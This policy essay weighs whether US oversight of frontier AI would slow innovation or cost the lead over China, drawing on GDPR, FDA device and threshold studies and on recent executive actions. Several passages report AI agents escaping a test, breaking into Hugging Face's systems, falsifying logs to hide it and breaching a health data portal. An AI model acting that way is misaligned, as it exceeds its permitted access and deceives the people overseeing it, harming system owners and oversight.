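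Regulation is only one possible cause of the contrast between Europe and the United States. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that venture capital investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP a year in the European Union and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. With less capital available, European founders would have struggled to raise money even under American rules.

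Thierer's principle also has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so part of the disagreement is whether frontier models pose one. Such a threat was easier to deny in 2024 than after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Europe's privacy law

The best-studied recent example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies use personal data.

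Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the loss was not limited to unpopular apps. They estimate that in the long run consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would be 32 percent lower. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

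The law covered anyone with users in the EU, so the economists had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Their surplus figure also leaves out any gains in privacy. Still, a drop of this size is hard to attribute to chance.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier paper by three of the economists behind the transatlantic study, compared the change in EU venture capital deals after the law with the change in American deals over the same period. According to the journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, and by 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. The effects were largest in the first six months, and only some of them lasted through the next six.

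The 2025 study suggests that uncertainty was part of the reason. Deals led by American investors in EU companies fell by 20.63 percent, while those led by EU investors fell by less, and that drop was not statistically significant. Distant investors find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with a vague law. American investors also took part in more deals led by a European partner, who could presumably judge compliance better.

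These studies are good evidence about how broad, vague rules affect small companies, but weaker evidence about frontier AI. The GDPR applied to hobbyists with flashlight apps as well as to Google, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly everyone. Frontier developers also have far more money to absorb the cost. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of $4.5 billion. A legal bill that would shut down a small app would be a tiny fraction of that budget. The findings on investors are more relevant to frontier AI, because a company that loses about $5 billion in a year depends on outside money.

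### Companies near a threshold

Exempting small companies may itself do damage. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, studied French rules that apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

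The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues also examined what happened when a company's export markets grew, which normally leads it to innovate more. Companies just under the threshold responded much less than others, apparently because they did not want to grow past it. The economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The harm was confined to incremental patents, since a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for a big invention rather than end up just past it.

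An AI developer might likewise stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. That makes sense for a company building a cheap mid-range model, but not for one trying to lead the field, which would give up capability to save on paperwork. Most of the French loss also came from larger companies innovating less, not from companies staying just below the threshold. Part of the French burden grows with payroll, so an audit fee that stays roughly fixed as a company grows should discourage expansion less.

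### Waiting for approval

Medical devices are the closest comparison for licensing, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many of them before sale. High-risk (Class III) devices generally need clinical evidence. Makers of most Class II devices need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and makers of most Class I devices need only register. In one survey of mainly young companies, getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

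*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar devices that it did not move. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent, with the largest gains among small companies that had little experience with regulators. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after these moves, and they fell after moves from Class II to Class I.

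The percentages sound less dramatic next to the underlying numbers. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler points out that new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of only 0.5, with about 30 percent of them from new entrants. He also calls the results on adverse events somewhat noisy. Rogers's findings cover mature technology, and he says that easing review early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, can increase risk. Frontier models are at that early stage, so his study supports loosening a license requirement over time more than it supports never having one.

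*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) may matter more to frontier AI developers. It found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 34 percent (7.2 months) longer for approval than later entrants. The delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing the device to market, and small companies were less likely to go first. Earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for pioneers, so a licensing system does not have to disadvantage them. But a leading AI company would nearly always be applying with something new, so any delay for going first could affect it repeatedly.

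Testing products before approval does have benefits. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the stricter American medical device rules with Europe's and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the extra testing. Doctors can use that knowledge for as long as they use the device. Test results on an AI model lose value faster if the developer replaces the model within months, though the testers' methods carry over to the next one.

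### What has happened to AI so far

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI, is the only large count of delayed AI releases. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

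Most of that regulation was data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act, which has its own rules for general-purpose models, had caused any delays. This is only weak evidence that the Act does not cause them, because those rules had applied for only ten months of the period studied and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and companies do not always give their real reasons for a delay.

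Even so, critics can fairly say that regulation has already kept some AI products from Europeans, though delays for the highest-ranked models have mostly been modest. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although EU software developers could use the model right away.

Evidence on the cost of compliance is thinner. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) made a preliminary estimate for general-purpose models under a clause in the European Parliament's draft, but the final Act imposes different duties. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers under California's privacy rules. The official estimate for a risk assessment is 120 hours in the first year. Claude's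 and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's were 90 to 250. At $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to $174,000. These are guesses rather than measurements, and the wide disagreement among them mainly shows that the real cost is unknown.

The LessWrong post *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.* quotes a study that puts the first-year cost of the same privacy package at about $3.4 billion. The package is not a frontier AI law, and critics who cite totals like this should add that the cost is spread over a very large number of ordinary businesses.

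The direct costs of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, look low. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law omits the annual outside audits that SB 1047, vetoed by the governor in 2024, would have required. It also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 would have allowed up to 30 percent of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) considered SB 53's ultimate effect on innovation unclear, and no study has since measured its effect on investment.

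### Who can afford an audit?

Suppose, for illustration, that an annual audit costs $1 million regardless of the developer's size. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for two companies, first without and then with an exemption for companies with revenue under $100 million.

| Rule | Company with $20 million in revenue | Company with $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 5% | 0.2% |
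| Exemption under $100 million | 0% | 0.2% |

Without the exemption, the audit takes 25 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue. If both companies keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the audit takes half of the smaller one's profit and 2 percent of the larger one's. The exemption solves this problem but creates a threshold like the French one. A company whose revenue grows from $99 million to $101 million has to start spending about 1 percent of it on the audit.

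A company with $20 million in revenue could train a frontier model only with a great deal of investors' money. The cost of chips already keeps most newcomers out, and a $1 million audit would add little to an expense of several billion dollars. A license that takes months to obtain is a more serious obstacle, because an established company can sell its existing products while it waits, and a newcomer may have none.

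Thierer and Chilson suspect that large companies want regulation because incumbents who help design the rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. That seemed more plausible when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. But the industry's later behavior doesn't fit the theory very well. CSIS describes significant industry pushback against SB 1047, a bill that companies should have welcomed if they expected heavy regulation to protect them. Large companies may simply like rules that cost them little, which would explain why the laws that passed closely resemble what the leading developers already did.

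### Costs that fall on other people

Supporters of regulation reply that the market price of a risky model is wrong because it leaves out the harm the model could do to other people, which economists call an external cost. A developer earns the profit from releasing the model early, while strangers bear most of the damage if it helps someone start an epidemic.

Lawsuits can make an AI company pay for harm only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss to society of $1 billion. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on preventing the disaster, even though prevention is worth twenty times as much to society.

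The argument is weaker for smaller disasters. According to CSIS, American bills on frontier AI typically set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the largest developers could pay a $1 billion judgment. For harms of that size, liability might work nearly as well as regulation if victims could prove which model was responsible.

Rogers has some evidence that liability improves safety. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with its rules, and safety improved, mostly among large companies. Small companies can escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. This evidence supports critics who prefer lawsuits to licenses, but it weakens the case for also exempting small developers from oversight, since they have the least to lose in a lawsuit.

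Innovation has external benefits too. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) say that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and they concede that overregulating nuclear power arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. They reject both an FDA-style license and a hands-off approach. They want the government to spend heavily on expertise and information now so that it can regulate competently if it has to. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible because taxpayers would pay most of the costs. This is a plausible defense of disclosure and testing programs, but not of a bill that makes developers wait for a permit.

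### Clearer rules

Regulation can also remove uncertainty, and the evidence on this point favors its supporters more than critics usually admit. In the device study, approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines. GovAI's figures fit the same pattern. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back fewer models in Britain. GovAI attributes this partly to the EU clarifying the rules more slowly and enforcing them more aggressively. There were no such delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026, after regulators in both places had explained more of what they wanted.

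A statute that lists the required tests could therefore be better for investors than the improvised controls on Anthropic's models or a permit that depends on the applicant's reputation.

Compliance may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Small companies would benefit most, since they can't spread the cost of a legal department over billions in sales. But automating a company's application would not speed up the agency's review of it.

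### Do size thresholds hold?

The simplest way to address worries about small companies is to exempt them. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act also has size tiers.

Critics answer that a fixed threshold catches more companies every year. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites an Epoch AI projection of about ten models at or above 10^26 operations by 2026, with rapid growth after that. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law each year, but these take effect only if legislators act. CSIS notes that the EU's threshold is lower than the American ones and that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

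Whether drift is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to cover only the few companies at the frontier, it should rise as the frontier advances. But if a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone build a weapon, it does not become safer when more companies can afford to train it. Lawmakers would then want evidence that the danger had passed, or that defenses had improved, before raising the threshold.

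Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, separately object that rules could burden companies that only modify or hold a model someone else trained. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, explains that SB 53's compute total includes later fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. On a broad reading, a small company could become a frontier developer by making a minor change to a very large model. SB 53's revenue test would spare the company the heaviest duties, but a licensing bill without such a test could require it to get a permit. The 2024 model bill would also have required a permit just to hold the weights of a high-concern system.

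Some duties are hard for an open-weight developer of any size. It can test a model and publish a safety plan before release, as a closed developer can, but it cannot limit deployment to approved users or recall the model later, because other people already have copies. Thierer and Chilson expect a new AI agency to favor today's leading companies over open-source models, and permits tied to named users would have that effect even if officials did not intend it.

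## Would oversight cost the United States its lead, or protect it?

Federal rules would bind only companies under U.S. jurisdiction. Opponents say China would use any delay to overtake these companies, and that an authoritarian government would then have the most powerful AI. Supporters of oversight reply that the United States could also lose its lead if a rival stole its best models or an accident turned the public against AI, though the two sides often have different rules in mind.

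### The China objection

The Trump administration has argued against heavy regulation since its first weeks in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that overly restrictive rules would paralyze the technology. At the United Nations that September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes tyrants more likely to exploit AI. In November 2026 President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

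Some investors agree. Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch in 2025, campaigns against candidates whose AI policies it thinks would help China take the lead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it cannot show what a rule for a handful of frontier developers would cost.

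Even some supporters of oversight accept part of the objection. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that heavy-handed rules adopted by the United States alone could hold back American companies while leaving foreign ones free. The American lead, it says, depends on private money. In 2024 private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. The report also says the Chinese Communist Party can override inconvenient domestic rules more easily than an American president can.

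Opponents of regulation cite Europe as a warning. European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2 percent in 2024. The EU's AI Act can't explain much of that fall, because it came into force only in August 2024. Older rules such as the GDPR may have contributed, but so may Europe's shortage of venture capital.

### How far behind is China?

The usual measure of the gap is the number of months since the leading models reached the follower's current level. Epoch AI estimates this with an index that combines many tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has made its own estimate for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compare only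 cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Open-weight models matter here because the strongest are mostly Chinese.

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models (CAISI) | about 8 months |
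| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber only (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's estimate may be high because two of its nine tests used questions that developers could not have seen in advance, so models could not score well by memorizing answers. Britain's institute had measured a wider cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure is near the bottom of that older range, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

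According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", that they had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch, by contrast, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The two use different measures, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close, but it is unsafe to assume that the American lead is large.

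The gap is widest on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious kind of break-in, running the attacker's own commands on the target, was achieved by the strongest models in 20 cases on average and by Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

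A model that trails by six months can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. American rules would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing the model. Even the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lead does give Americans time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

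### How much of the lead would a rule use up?

Suppose the lead is seven months and each new American model has to wait three months for a review, about as long as the Romney bill would allow for a first review. If development continues during the reviews, customers get models that are four months ahead of China's rather than seven. That lead doesn't shrink further with each new model, because the delays don't accumulate. The developer, and any part of the government with access, would still have the better model during the review.

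A small drag on research does more harm in the long run. If rules made American progress 10 percent slower, the country would lose 1.2 months of its lead every year and the whole seven-month lead in just under six years. A halt to training is worse still, because each month of it shortens the lead by a month. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until the government had set up a new agency. The Romney bill allowed 180 days to establish an office within an existing department, so a pause of that kind could use up most of the lead before the new agency had reviewed anything.

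These calculations assume that Chinese developers would maintain their pace whatever American developers did. That is doubtful if they learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many requests for attack code, which leaves little to copy.

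If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, slower American releases would slow China too, and part of the objection fails. But Chinese companies also do original research, and the size of the lead does not show how much of their progress comes from copying and how much from research.

Some measures would barely reduce the lead. Reporting a serious incident takes staff a few hours or days. Government testers can work while the developer finishes its own checks. Strong security is expensive and can annoy researchers who want easy access to the model, but it does not delay a release until an official approves it. The argument about China is therefore strong against pauses and fairly strong against licenses that officials are slow to grant, but weak against reporting and security rules.

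Egan and colleagues mostly recommend measures that would put little of the US lead at risk. They want Congress to fund CAISI properly and protect whistleblowers, and officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They do not propose a license or a pause. Vance and Kratsios were attacking broad and excessive regulation, so a supporter of these measures could agree with much of what they said.

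The administration itself regulates chip exports to protect the lead. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the export limits, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". If he is right, access to chips may affect the size of the lead more than any safety rule for American developers.

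### Could oversight protect the lead?

The full name of the Romney bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, suggests that oversight could protect the country's lead. Its findings cover the danger that terrorists or hostile states will misuse AI, and testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond, but they do not explain how oversight would protect the lead. A separate statement of purpose says that the government should address extreme risks "yet also ensure" that the industry keeps its advantage over foreign adversaries. The bill thus treats safety and the lead as two goals to pursue together, without claiming that one produces the other.

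The bill's cybersecurity standards bear most directly on the American lead. A theft of model weights could erase that lead overnight, which no review or audit could do. Companies also have too little reason to prevent theft, because the harm to national security falls on others. The thief's gain would fade as American developers released better models, unless the stolen model also helped the thief build better ones.

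In the best-known theft case, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The case did not involve model weights, but it shows that insiders steal from leading AI companies, and security standards are aimed partly at insiders.

Supporters also say that oversight would give officials early warning of dangerous abilities, which can appear sooner than expected. Most of the expert virologists in one survey thought that no AI model would outperform a top virology team at laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists in 2025. Companies know the most about their models, but the government knows things about weapons and foreign threats that companies do not. Egan and colleagues argue that officials who see a new ability early can deal with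 that particular danger without restricting the whole field. Officials can also use the same ability for defense.

Voluntary cooperation has provided some of this. Anthropic has worked with the government's nuclear security agency since early 2024 to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In the spring of 2026, the company withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and Mythos alarmed a White House that had shown little interest in such dangers. No statute was needed for this warning, which supports the critics' case. But the warning depended on the company's choice, and companies do not always keep their promises on time. Google agreed in 2024 to report on its models' abilities, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a brief account of what the model could do.

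The argument about accidents is that one would frighten the public, politicians would respond with rules much harsher than the danger justifies, and investment would stop. The think tank's example is nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 killed nobody, but after it and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years.

This history helps supporters of oversight less than they suggest. American utilities had already cut reactor orders sharply before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Three Mile Island also had a federal license, so regulation prevented neither the accident nor the reaction to it. At most, regulation limited the damage by requiring the containment building, which kept most of the radioactive material inside.

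The events of 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the bill to ban superintelligence followed in September, and AI was a major issue for voters in November. The break-in was not the only cause, since voters also had other worries, including data centers. Even so, soon after an accident with no reported deaths, the industry faced a proposal far harsher than the audits and incident reports it had faced before. An industry that wants to avoid a pause has good reason to accept rules that make the next accident less likely.

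The last claimed benefit of oversight is public trust in AI. A 2024 Pew survey found that twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. People who distrust a technology may not use it, and a country gains little from leading in a technology that its businesses avoid. Aviation is a hopeful precedent. Airlines asked for federal safety rules in the early twentieth century because nervous passengers stayed away, and Egan and colleagues credit the Federal Aviation Administration, founded in 1958, with helping the industry expand.

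But that agency certifies each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, which is much closer to licensing than anything the think tank recommends. Air passengers also care whether their plane will crash, while a business choosing an AI product may care more about price and accuracy than about catastrophic risk. There is little direct evidence that oversight of frontier models would increase AI use.

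### The laboratories' own views

The leading companies became more willing to discuss supervision after the summer's incidents. Nearly 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In the autumn many AI leaders said that governments could play a crucial part in supervising the pace of development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for humanity to keep control.

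Such statements weaken the idea that only outsiders want AI development slowed, but they do not show how much restraint the companies would accept. The accord that six chief executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and AP found it unclear how much oversight they would tolerate. A chief executive can ask the government to slow every company without offering to slow down alone, since a company that did so would lose ground to its competitors. This is the China objection applied to companies instead of countries.

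### Slowing down together

A slowdown that included China would avoid that problem. China already regulates AI, though not in a way that limits the speed of development. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The rules mostly control political content, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The claim that Chinese developers face no rules is therefore false, but the prediction that they would keep training while Americans waited may still be right.

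Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far produced little that would slow AI development in either country. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

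The alarm over Mythos revived the talks. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said in November that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, although no written statement included this. Trump also said that both leaders want regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). None of these agreements limits how fast either country trains models.

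The main objection to a real limit is that neither side could check whether the other was obeying it. Plan A, the proposal for joint American and Chinese control of chips, relies on inspections. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, and the largest data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors would have far more trouble finding chips that a country had bought earlier or smuggled, or research that made training cheaper. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a large customer of Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. If the United States cannot keep track of chips that an American company sells, it would struggle to count those inside China.

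But verification only has to catch a violation before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. With a lead of seven months, the United States could miss a few months of secret Chinese training and still be ahead when it found out. The lead also makes an agreement unattractive to Beijing, because a freeze would lock China into second place. China would probably ask for better chips in return, and granting them would shrink the lead that makes cheating tolerable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on.

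Even the channel that the United States and China plan to use to warn each other of serious AI incidents requires some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report such incidents. Congress has not yet created such a system.

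## Can the executive restrict AI models under laws it already has?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but two presidents have acted on them using statutes written for other purposes. In 2023 Joe Biden used a Korean War-era law on military production to make developers report on their training runs. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models and procurement law to shut the company out of defense contracts. Free-market critics objected to both presidents' actions, and by 2026 some liberal critics had joined them.

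### When an old statute is not enough

A president has no general power to regulate business. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. A president can use an executive order to direct agencies to use their existing powers but not to give them new ones.

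Officials facing a new technology therefore look for an old statute with broad wording. The major questions doctrine limits how much power they can claim under it. A court considers how much money and how many people the policy affects, and whether the agency has used the statute this way before. If the claimed power is vast or surprising enough, the agency must show that Congress clearly granted it, and a plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough.

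In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had not clearly given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to push power companies from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction." A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court struck down the education secretary's cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, which he had based on a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programs during an emergency.

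The Court applied similar reasoning to President Trump's tariffs in February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Court held, again six to three, that this does not include the power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Institute for Law & AI had listed the act among the more promising sources of authority for licensing AI, but it looks less promising after this ruling.

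In 2024, agencies also lost the advantage they had under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that rule, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new. If Congress has explicitly left a choice to the agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and had sensible reasons.

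Together these rulings make it very hard to build a licensing system for the whole AI industry on an old law. They are less of an obstacle to an order affecting one company, because a single order rarely looks like a vast new power. Judges also tend to defer to the president on national security. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

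### Biden's reporting rule

Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release it.

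The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of a factory's other work. The act also lets him demand information he needs to administer it. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries that supply the military. The administration reasoned that the military would come to depend on AI too, so officials needed to know whether the leading models were reliable and safe from theft.

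In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Thierer testified that the order used the act, which was meant to encourage production, to curtail some kinds of innovation. He cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general told the Commerce Department that the order was not about "encouraging the production of anything". He also objected to language urging the Federal Trade Commission to police AI more aggressively, which he thought could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized.

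The objection about production would have been very strong against a licensing requirement, since nothing in the act suggests that officials may stop a company from making something. It is weaker against a reporting requirement, because the act lets officials collect information. But the Commerce Department had mostly surveyed companies about what they already made, while the order required continuing reports on models that did not exist yet. Some of the safety tests also had more to do with protecting the public than with military supply.

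No court ruled on this. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finish it, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Thierer had told the subcommittee that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen", and that Congress should therefore write a more stable policy.

### From voluntary review to export controls

Trump's order on frontier models, signed on June 2, 2026, asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, report that officials would test the models for "advanced cyber capabilities". The developer and the government would then choose partners to get early access to a powerful model and use it to find and repair weaknesses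 in important systems.

The order did not specify what would make a model dangerous enough to count, or what the government would do if it found a serious problem. But it stated that it was not intended to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, praised it for that reason. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

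On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of order the Commerce Department had used to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the company had just released. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not find a workable way to exclude only foreigners, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including American customers.

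Lutnick justified the export controls by saying that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Another company had claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Cato's Londoño writes that the government supported its case with verbal evidence and no reported expert evaluation. Anthropic maintained that officials had helped test the model beforehand and had assured the company it was safe.

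The controls lasted 18 days. On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable came back with new safeguards that limited its abilities and more often passed a user's request to a weaker model. The government had therefore used an export law to obtain a change in an American product sold largely to Americans.

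### Was the export order lawful?

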